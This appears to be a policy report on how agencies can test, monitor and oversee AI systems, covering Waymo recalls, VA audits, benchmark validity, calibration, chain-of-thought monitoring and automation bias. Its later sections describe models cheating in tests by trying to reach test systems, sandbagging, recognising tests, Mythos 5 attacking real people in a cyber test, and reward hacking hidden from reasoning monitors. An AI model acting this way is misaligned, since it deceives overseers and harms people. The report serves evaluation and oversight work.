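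California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, for the second time that year in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 20 November, the company announced two recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026), which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One concerned closed lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

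Other recalls involved uncommon situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop.

These failures are compatible with the 82% figure. Almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided were collisions with other vehicles at intersections. It reports 15 intersection crashes of this kind and would have expected 404 from human drivers. Intersections are common, so they have a large effect on the average. Closed freeway lanes don't affect it, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Even if the comparison included freeways, a car that drove through a construction site without hitting anyone would not count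 as an injury crash.

California's order matched the evidence fairly well, since it stopped Waymo from using freeways but still allowed its cars on city streets. A benefits agency could do something similar by keeping the assistant for ordinary claims and sending the types it handles badly straight to caseworkers. After fixing the assistant, the agency should test those types of claims separately. To show that fewer than 1 in 100 cars would enter a closure, Waymo would need about 300 independent encounters with closures and no failures, however many million ordinary miles its cars had driven.

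### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

An agency could handle unfamiliar claims more safely if the assistant were less confident when it was likely to be wrong. A calibrated system's confidence matches how often it is right, so 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct.

Suppose the assistant makes recommendations on 10,000 claims for a new disability benefit, each with 95% confidence, and 87% of them prove right. The agency would expect 500 errors and get 1,300. If it had told caseworkers to spend less time on recommendations above 90% confidence, they would give these claims the least attention.

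Engineers can correct the confidence figures, but they need recent claims with known answers to compare them against. In this case, they could make the assistant display 87% where it used to display 95%. The correction may fail when conditions shift again. Calibration alone also doesn't make confidence figures useful. An assistant that was right on 96% of claims and gave 96% confidence on every one would be perfectly calibrated, but caseworkers could not use its confidence to choose which claims to check.

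Conformal prediction is a method that gives a set of possible decisions instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right decision. For a 99% guarantee, the agency could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 999 claims with known right decisions that the developers did not use in training.
2. Give each claim a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right decision.
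3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 990th, which is 99% of 999 + 1. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For each new claim, keep every decision whose score would be 0.8 or less, which means every decision with a probability of at least 0.2.

If the model assigns a new claim probabilities of 0.95 for approval, 0.03 for refusal and 0.02 for requesting more evidence, the set contains only approval. If the probabilities are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, the set contains both approval and refusal, so a caseworker knows the claim needs a closer look. The guarantee holds no matter how poor the model is, but a poor model produces larger, less useful sets.

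The method assumes that the old and new claims are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any pattern in the data. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. After the legislature lowered the savings limit, the sets might contain the right decision only 95% of the time while looking the same as before. Statisticians can reweight the scores for a known change in the mix of inputs, but they can't correct for a change in the rules without correct answers under the new rules.

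Even without a shift, the 99% guarantee is an average over all claims. The sets could contain the right decision for 99.5% of most claimants and only 94.5% of the 10% who write in a second language. An agency that wants the guarantee to hold for each group has to collect enough claims from each group and calculate a separate threshold for it.

### Monitoring when the right answer arrives late

These corrections depend on knowing the right answer for each case (the ground truth), which an agency often has to wait for. If a benefits appeal takes six months, the assistant will make about 100,000 more recommendations before the agency learns that the original one was wrong. Appeals are also a biased source of ground truth, because people whom the agency wrongly approves have little reason to appeal.

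The weekly check of 200 random claims gives results sooner and covers both kinds of error. It is good at detecting a rise in common mistakes but poor at finding rare ones. Caseworkers would check 10,400 claims in a year. Even if they found no serious failures, the 95% upper bound on the serious failure rate would be about 0.03%, or 58 failures a year across all claims.

The agency could instead choose 100 claims at random and another 100 from categories it considers risky, such as claims for a new benefit or claims where the system had low confidence in its recommendation. This would find more faults for the same amount of work. When estimating the overall error rate, analysts would have to give the extra claims less weight, because the sample would contain a much larger share of difficult claims than the agency normally receives.

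Analysts can also look for changes in the inputs, which they can measure on the day a claim arrives. One common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ(*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) ln(*aᵢ*/*eᵢ*)

The agency divides claims into categories. For each category *i*, *eᵢ* is the expected share of claims, usually from the original test data, and *aᵢ* is the actual share now. Suppose online and paper claims were each half of the total, and online claims have risen to 70%. The online term is 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.067, and the paper term is −0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.102, so the index is about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 mean little change and those above 0.25 mean a large change, so 0.17 would justify a closer look.

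The index has several blind spots:

- It doesn't measure harm. The assistant may handle online claims better than paper ones, in which case the shift would reduce its errors.
- It does not detect pure concept shift. If the savings limit changes but the claims don't, the index stays at zero.
- It hardly reacts to rare cases. If an unusual type of claim rises from 0.1% of the total to 0.5%, it has become five times as common, but the index is less than 0.01.
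- It has no finite value when a category had no claims in the test data, so analysts usually substitute a small positive share.

An agency therefore needs both the quick measure of inputs and the slower check of results. It also needs ways to hear about unusual individual cases, because one complaint from a claimant who received someone else's medical history may be the first sign of a fault that neither would reveal.

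### What auditors found

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large health service for veterans, had no reliable way to learn of such cases. Its Office of Inspector General (OIG), an internal watchdog, examined two general-purpose chat tools that staff could use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that VA did not class either tool as high-impact, so it did not apply the minimum practices in M-25-21.

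Staff were using the tools for clinical work anyway. Of 135 prompts they had shared on an internal application, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising patients' care. VA did classify Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact, so systems doing similar work had very different safeguards. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspector general rejected the comparison because the tools write new material, such as an entry for a patient's record, instead of finding existing pages.

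At the time, neither tool could search the web, so their knowledge was out of date and they were vulnerable to concept shift whenever medical advice changed. VA has since reported that Copilot Chat can search the web.

VA's system for reporting patient safety problems receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspector general searched it for any mention of AI and found none. The search could have missed AI failures because the reporting form had no category for AI and VA could not identify which records AI had helped to write. A safety manager could record the harm to a patient without knowing that a chat tool had contributed to it. The 3/*n* upper bound, which would be 1 in 60,000 here, does not apply because the submissions were not independent trials that recorded every AI failure.

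The inspector general cited a study of AI-written clinical notes in which the AI omitted 3.5% of sentences containing relevant information, and 17% of those omissions were major. That is about one major omission for every 170 relevant sentences. The rate at VA could be higher or lower, depending on the tools and how staff word their prompts. The inspector general did not measure the tools' error rate or find that they had injured anyone.

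One VA leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". M-25-21 tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, but it also requires safeguards proportionate to the risk. The classification determined which of those instructions had more effect in practice.

In VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 15 January, the inspector general first warned of a potential safety risk. VA responded by bringing its patient safety centre into its AI governance and starting work on a reporting category for AI. It accepted the final review's three recommendations, one of them only in principle, with a target completion date of April 2027, 15 months after the warning.

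The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has found weaknesses in how agencies report on AI and learn from their experience with it. The number of systems to check is also growing quickly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts 1,110 reported AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) calls on agencies to collect lessons from buying AI and apply them to later purchases. If the benefits agency did this, a department buying a similar assistant could learn which types of claim to test first.

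Auditors also found that the Small Business Administration did not consistently meet federal requirements to disclose how it uses AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*. When an agency leaves a system off its public list of AI systems, outside researchers may not know to ask how often it fails, and other agencies that use the same product may not know whom to warn.

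## When test results do not predict behaviour in use

An agency can list all its AI systems, test each one, and still get good results that do not hold in use. The test may measure something other than what the agency cares about, or the model may have seen the questions in training. The testers may have failed to draw out what the model can do. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently. Running more trials does not fix any of these problems. If the benefits agency tested its claims assistant on 100,000 claims instead of 1,000, it might only get a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

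### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability or property it is meant to measure. Suppose a supplier tells the benefits agency that its model scores 92% on a "legal reasoning" benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. A model could get that score and still be bad at finding the relevant facts in 40 pages of scanned letters, noticing that a document is missing and applying a rule that changed last year, all of which a caseworker has to do.

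*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers design benchmarks for language models. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, to 2,189. A language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its designers concluded.

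| Part of the design | What the reviewers found | What it means for a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested | Two "safety" scores may concern different things |
| Tasks | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks | A good score may not carry over to a caseworker's job |
| Choice of questions | 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets, and another 27.0% did so partly | The questions may leave out the difficult cases |
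| Comparison of models | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | The higher-scoring model may have been lucky |
| Justification | 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to | For the rest, the buyer has to work this out |

Questions that are easy to obtain can be unrepresentative in ways that are hard to spot. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers. The benefits agency could make a similar mistake by testing its assistant only on claims that went to appeal. Those claims come with carefully argued answers, but they are more contentious than typical claims.

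Nearly every article in the review had at least one weakness, but the reviewers examined how people had built the benchmarks, not how misleading the scores were. Their percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review may also have missed important benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

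One way to check a benchmark is to compare its scores with those from other tests. They should correlate with scores from tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and much less with scores from tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a "fairness" benchmark ranks 20 models in almost the same order as a general knowledge quiz, it may mostly be measuring general knowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to examine 56 benchmarks.

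A model can also get a high score by cheating, which testers would mistake for skill if they looked only at final scores. UK AISI has caught models attempting to cheat in its capability tests, and treats its counts as minimums because its monitoring may miss some attempts. In one cyber test, which staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

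### Test questions that leak into training

Contamination happens when a model's training data includes the test questions or something close to them. Developers collect large amounts of text from the internet, where people post benchmark questions and answers, so contamination can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, is a likely case. Bean and colleagues report that models' scores dropped significantly when researchers tested them on new problems of the same kind.

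Suppose the claims assistant's true error rate is 6%, but 300 of the agency's 1,000 test claims were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will make about 42 errors on the other 700, for an apparent error rate of 4.2%. On 1,000 fresh claims, it would make about 60 errors. The gap of 18 errors suggests contamination, but chance could plausibly explain it, so contamination on this scale is hard to prove from scores alone.

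An agency's own records make a safer test than a public benchmark, but they can still become unreliable. If the agency sends the supplier the 40 claims that the assistant got wrong, the supplier can train the model on them, and a second test on the same 1,000 claims would then show an improvement that might not extend to other claims. Developers can also fit a model to a test without copying its questions, by keeping whichever changes raise the score. Bean and colleagues recommend holding some questions back. They also suggest adding to GSM8K a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets developers search their training data for the test and remove it.

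### Abilities that the test does not reveal

Poor elicitation can hide a danger, but it might instead lead the benefits agency to reject a good product. An assistant that gets 9% of claims wrong with the supplier's default instructions might get only 4% wrong once someone gives it the agency's rules of evidence.

Models can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, reports that by the end of 2025 UK AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but had no evidence yet of them trying to do so spontaneously. In December 2025, UK AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Sandbagging matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a low score there can clear a model for release, whereas an assistant that deliberately did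 badly on benefit claims would probably lose the contract.

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that someone is testing it. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Inconsistent data and unrealistic responses from tools can reveal a test. In a test of the claims assistant, the clue might be 50 claimants who were all born on 1 January, or a bank that reports the same balance for everyone.

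The simplest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to count how often it raises the possibility in its answers or written reasoning. In a test by UK AISI, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as people intend (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

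Counting these remarks misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, so Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews the record of each test, and a judge model then scores the record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's records scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

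The 96% and the 43% come from different tests and measure different things. A model's reasoning can include the possibility that it is being tested without this affecting its behaviour.

### Why suspicion does not prove bad intent

A model can suspect that it is being tested without intending to deceive anyone. Its training data probably contains many descriptions of AI tests, and some test scenarios would be strange in real life, so an observant model should notice the signs. A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way in use. Anthropic's principles for Claude say that it is "fine and good" to flag a suspected test, but that Claude should behave as if the consequences may be real.

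An agency needs evaluation invariance, which means that the model behaves the same way whether or not it identifies a situation as a test. Researchers can check for this by changing how likely the model is to identify a situation as a test and seeing whether its behaviour changes. They can make this more likely by telling the model the purpose of the test, or less likely by making the scenario more realistic or weakening the internal activity that represents the idea of a test.

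SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate on the same test shifted by 74 percentage points when OpenAI gave it a different objective. The model was unchanged, so much of its score depended on how it interpreted the task. People also change their answers when they learn what an examiner is marking, so the shift need not involve deceit. An agency that saw only one of the two scores could still badly misjudge the model.

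For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because a tester who knows only how often a model suspects a test cannot correct the results for that suspicion.

Awareness of being tested does not always make a model behave better. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cyber tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies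 behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of a fault, even if the model had identified the setting as one where nobody could get hurt, because the model may be wrong about what is simulated.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or greater awareness of the test. The difference matters to a buyer because only better training would carry over to real work.

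### How awareness weakens an agency's evidence

Suppose the benefits agency wants to let its assistant release payments. Testers run 1,000 scenarios in which the assistant could exceed its authority, and it never does. If the trials are independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. But if the assistant suspected a test in 960 of the scenarios, only the other 40 provide direct evidence of how it acts when it does not suspect a test. With no failures in 40 trials, the upper bound is about 7%.

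The failure rate that testers should expect to see is

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*u*

where *s* is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, *a* is its failure rate when it does, and *u* is its failure rate when it doesn't. If *s* is 0.96, *a* is zero and *u* is 5%, the expected rate is only 0.2%, or two failures in 1,000 scenarios. There would be about a 13% chance of seeing none at all.

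This calculation is too pessimistic if the model suspects it is being tested just as often in real use, because the 960 scenarios would then be good evidence too. An agency should therefore look for this suspicion in live work as well as in tests. It should also be cautious about the 40 scenarios in which the model did not suspect a test, because they may be unusually simple ones that needed little reasoning.

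Checking an assistant's work on live cases avoids much of this problem. When caseworkers re-decide 200 random claims each week, they can choose the claims after the assistant has dealt with them, so no claim contains a sign that it will be checked. This works for mistakes that an agency can accept discovering afterwards. The Pentagon needs to know how a planning system will behave in a war before one starts, and a military exercise differs from a war in ways that a capable model may detect.

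### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, often another AI model, can read this text and check for problems. If the claims assistant wrote that a letter contained no diagnosis but that approving the claim would be quicker, the monitor could stop the payment. The text can also show testers whether the model suspected it was being tested and whether it reached a correct answer for a bad reason.

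On hard problems, models use their written reasoning as a kind of working memory, so it often contains steps that led to the answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that monitors did better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions. Most models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. An agency could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. It would get similar ability and easier monitoring, but would pay more for computing.

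In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Events since then support calling it fragile.

UK AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Many decisions on benefit claims probably need less than 40 minutes of thought, so a model like this might be able to make them with little or no written reasoning for anyone to check.

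Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI gave no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". OpenAI's study had found that one common kind of training did not materially reduce monitorability, so the decline may have other causes, or may be greater in newer models.

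Written reasoning can also be misleading when it is complete. Mythos 5 wrote out its arguments that its targets were simulated, but the arguments were invalid. If the claims assistant writes that it refused a claim because a form was late, the agency cannot assume that this was the real cause. To check, the agency could change the date on the form so that it is on time and run the claim again. If the assistant still refuses, something else was enough to cause the refusal.

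### Google's penalty for discussing shortcuts

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. In training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might write a program that gives the right output only for the examples the grader uses. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning.

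The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. According to further details from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts that the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would have recorded a small fall in shortcuts even though the total had risen.

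This was one small run, not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The penalty probably caused the change in wording, because the model's discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without visible reasoning. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An agency that plans to rely on written reasoning should ask its supplier whether it has the same policy, and make the answer part of the contract.

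### What interpretability can give a government tester

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on explaining neural networks completely, by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete explanations have proved difficult, and more capable models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

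Research on tools that translate internal activity into words has progressed further. As a model processes a claim, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A "Jacobian lens" uses a table of averages to estimate how changes in those numbers affect what comes later in the model, and turns the result into words. This can reveal concepts that the model is using but has not written down. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that groups similar patterns of activity and discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. They describe the results as preliminary and have released the code.

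Suppose testers notice that the claims assistant often refuses people with foreign addresses, always citing missing documents. A lens shows the concept "fraud" becoming active as soon as the model reads the address. This suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, because the concept might be active without affecting the decision. The testers can then weaken the concept inside the model and rerun 100 of the refused claims. If 30 become approvals, and weakening an unrelated concept changes only two, the association with fraud probably caused many of the refusals.

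The same experiment demonstrates a simple form of steerability, one of the properties that NSPM-11 directs agencies to research. But an agency should not necessarily keep the adjustment. Weakening "fraud" could also make the assistant miss forged documents, so the agency would have to repeat its accuracy and security tests. It might do better to ask the supplier to retrain the model, then use the lens to check whether the association has gone.

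Testers need access to a model's internal activity to do any of this. They can get it by running their own copy of an open-weight model, but for a closed model they need the supplier's cooperation. A benefits agency is unlikely to have staff who can do this work, so it would probably depend on a body such as CAISSI or UK AISI.

Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In UK AISI's work on sandbagging, detectors that read internal activity did well at first, then got worse on larger models and harder tasks. An agency can use a worrying reading as a reason to investigate, but a clean reading is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

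### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves mathematically that software meets its specification for every input the proof covers, so it avoids several weaknesses of testing. Nobody has to choose representative cases, and the result can't depend on whether the software detects that it is being tested.

The main obstacle used to be the amount of expert work required. Experts took 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a project, listed on its *Frontier Red Team* page, in which its Claude model wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. A computer program can check each proof, so users do not have to trust the AI that wrote it, but they must still read the specification carefully. For example, one proof shows that certain test programs cannot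 crash with a memory error, but only if they run one task at a time and the input is below a set size.

Researchers cannot yet prove much about the general behaviour of a large language model. A proof needs an exact specification, and nobody knows how to write one for "recommend refusal only when the claimant does not qualify", because the input could be any letter a person might write. Model size is another obstacle, because a proof would have to account for how billions of parameters together affect the response to every possible letter. Proofs about AI models so far tend to cover narrow properties, such as the certified radius for small changes to a picture.

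The benefits agency can still use formal verification on the ordinary software around the model. For example, engineers could prove that the payment system never releases more than $5,000 without a caseworker's recorded approval, whatever the assistant writes. The proof would hold even if the model had a backdoor or behaved well only in tests. It would not show that the caseworker had read the claim before approving it.

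## People who check the system's output

Rules for high-stakes government AI usually rely on a person who can overrule the system. M-25-21, for example, requires human oversight. But a caseworker who approves a payment without reading the claim won't catch the system's mistakes. How many mistakes a reviewer prevents depends on their working conditions and on how people respond to advice from a machine.

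### What a reviewer needs

If it takes 10 minutes to read a claim properly, reviewing all 200,000 a year would take about 20 full-time caseworkers. If the benefits agency assigned five, they would have two and a half minutes per claim, which is too little to read a 40-page medical file.

Reviewers also need the claimant's original documents, because they can't tell from the assistant's summary whether it left out a diagnosis. They need to know the benefit rules well enough to decide the claim without help, and to have the authority to reject a recommendation without a supervisor's permission.

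An agency can unintentionally discourage staff from disagreeing with an AI system. Suppose a caseworker can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a page to reject it, and managers count finished claims. Every rejection then takes time away from other claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. The agency could reduce this problem by asking for a one-line reason for either decision.

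### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. People may act on wrong advice, or they may miss a problem because the system gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a system's advice despite good evidence that they should follow it.

Relying too much on an automated system can kill people, and so can wrongly rejecting its output. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. They were caused partly by faults in the Patriot missile's automated systems for tracking and identifying aircraft, and partly by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of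 the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner and shot the plane down.

### How review can add errors

The effect of a reviewer on the claims assistant depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the assistant's error rate, *c* the share of its wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, and *o* the share of its right recommendations that they wrongly overturn. The error rate after review is

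*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

Automation bias lowers *c*, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, and algorithm aversion raises *o*, the share of right ones that they overturn. Suppose 4% of the assistant's recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch half of those but overturn 3% of the right ones. The error rate is then 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.03, or 4.88%. Errors rise from 8,000 a year to 9,760, of which reviewers missed 4,000 and introduced 5,760. Reviewers add more errors than they remove because there are 24 right recommendations for every wrong one.

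| Situation | Errors that remain | Errors that reviewers introduce | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Review as above | 4,000 | 5,760 | 9,760 |
| Reviewers catch 75% of wrong recommendations | 2,000 | 5,760 | 7,760 |
| The assistant's error rate falls to 2% | 2,000 | 5,880 | 7,880 |
| Reviewers wrongly overturn only 1.5% | 4,000 | 2,880 | 6,880 |
| Reviewers see only the riskiest fifth of claims | 5,000 | 1,020 | 6,020 |

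Lowering *o*, the share of correct outputs that caseworkers wrongly override, by one percentage point prevents 1,920 errors a year. Lowering *e*, the assistant's error rate, by one point prevents 940, and raising *c*, the share of its errors that caseworkers catch, by one point prevents only 80. These improvements may not be equally easy to make. An agency that trains caseworkers only to be suspicious of the assistant could easily increase the number of errors. With the other figures unchanged, review reduces errors only if *o* is below about 2.1%.

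The last row of the table applies if the agency can pick out 40,000 claims that contain 6,000 of the 8,000 errors. Reviewers catch 3,000 of those 6,000 errors and wrongly overturn 3% of the 34,000 correct recommendations. The other 2,000 errors are in claims that nobody reviews. The same 20 caseworkers could also spend 50 minutes on each claim instead of 10, which would probably improve both *c* and *o*.

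The agency can measure both numbers with its weekly blind check of 200 random claims. A year of checks would cover 10,400 claims and include about 416 wrong recommendations, enough to estimate *c* to within about five percentage points. The estimate of *o* would be accurate to within about a third of a point.

The formula counts every error equally. An agency that considers wrongful refusals worse than wrongful approvals might reasonably accept more errors overall if review led to fewer wrongful refusals but more wrongful approvals.

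### Soldiers and aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries to test how readily people defer to a machine. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

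People who knew a little about AI were the most willing to defer to it. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, so these rates do not measure automation bias directly. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so very few people were at the top of the knowledge scale.

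Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a picture guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

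Cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. West Point teaches cadets about AI and its limits, so training may have reduced one kind of mistake without affecting the other. But the surveys took place three years apart, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of training. Some people who kept a wrong answer may also have been confident in it rather than distrustful of AI.

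### Judges and risk scores

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool is a fixed formula, much simpler than a language model, that uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime. In half of the cases, the court official received its scores and its recommendation on whether to require cash bail.

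Showing officials the scores changed their decisions but did not significantly change the outcomes. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials released 45% of people with a high score for new crime without cash bail when they could see the score, compared with 58% when they could not. Among all defendants, 28% of those in the group with scores and 27% of those in the other group went on to new criminal activity, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

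Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The scores were poor at separating high-risk people from low-risk ones, and bail seemed to affect the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If the second reason is right, even a perfect reviewer with a perfect score could have achieved little.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. Judges disagreed with the tool's recommendation about 30% of the time when they had not seen it and 25% when they had. Seeing it did not make their decisions significantly more accurate, and they were not reliably right when they overrode it. But the judges were still a useful check, because the tool alone would probably have done worse by imposing more unnecessary cash bail.

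In a second trial, in Utah, judges decided from paper files and were harsher than the tool. Figures in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) imply that judges required cash bail for about 80% of the people the tool recommended releasing. The share fell to about 72% when judges saw the recommendation. In Wisconsin, the tool was harsher than the judges. An agency therefore can't assume that reviewers elsewhere make the same kinds of mistakes as its own reviewers.

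### Doctors and caseworkers with language models

Language models write reasons and cite sources, which gives reviewers more to evaluate than a score. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided, then saw a model's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer.

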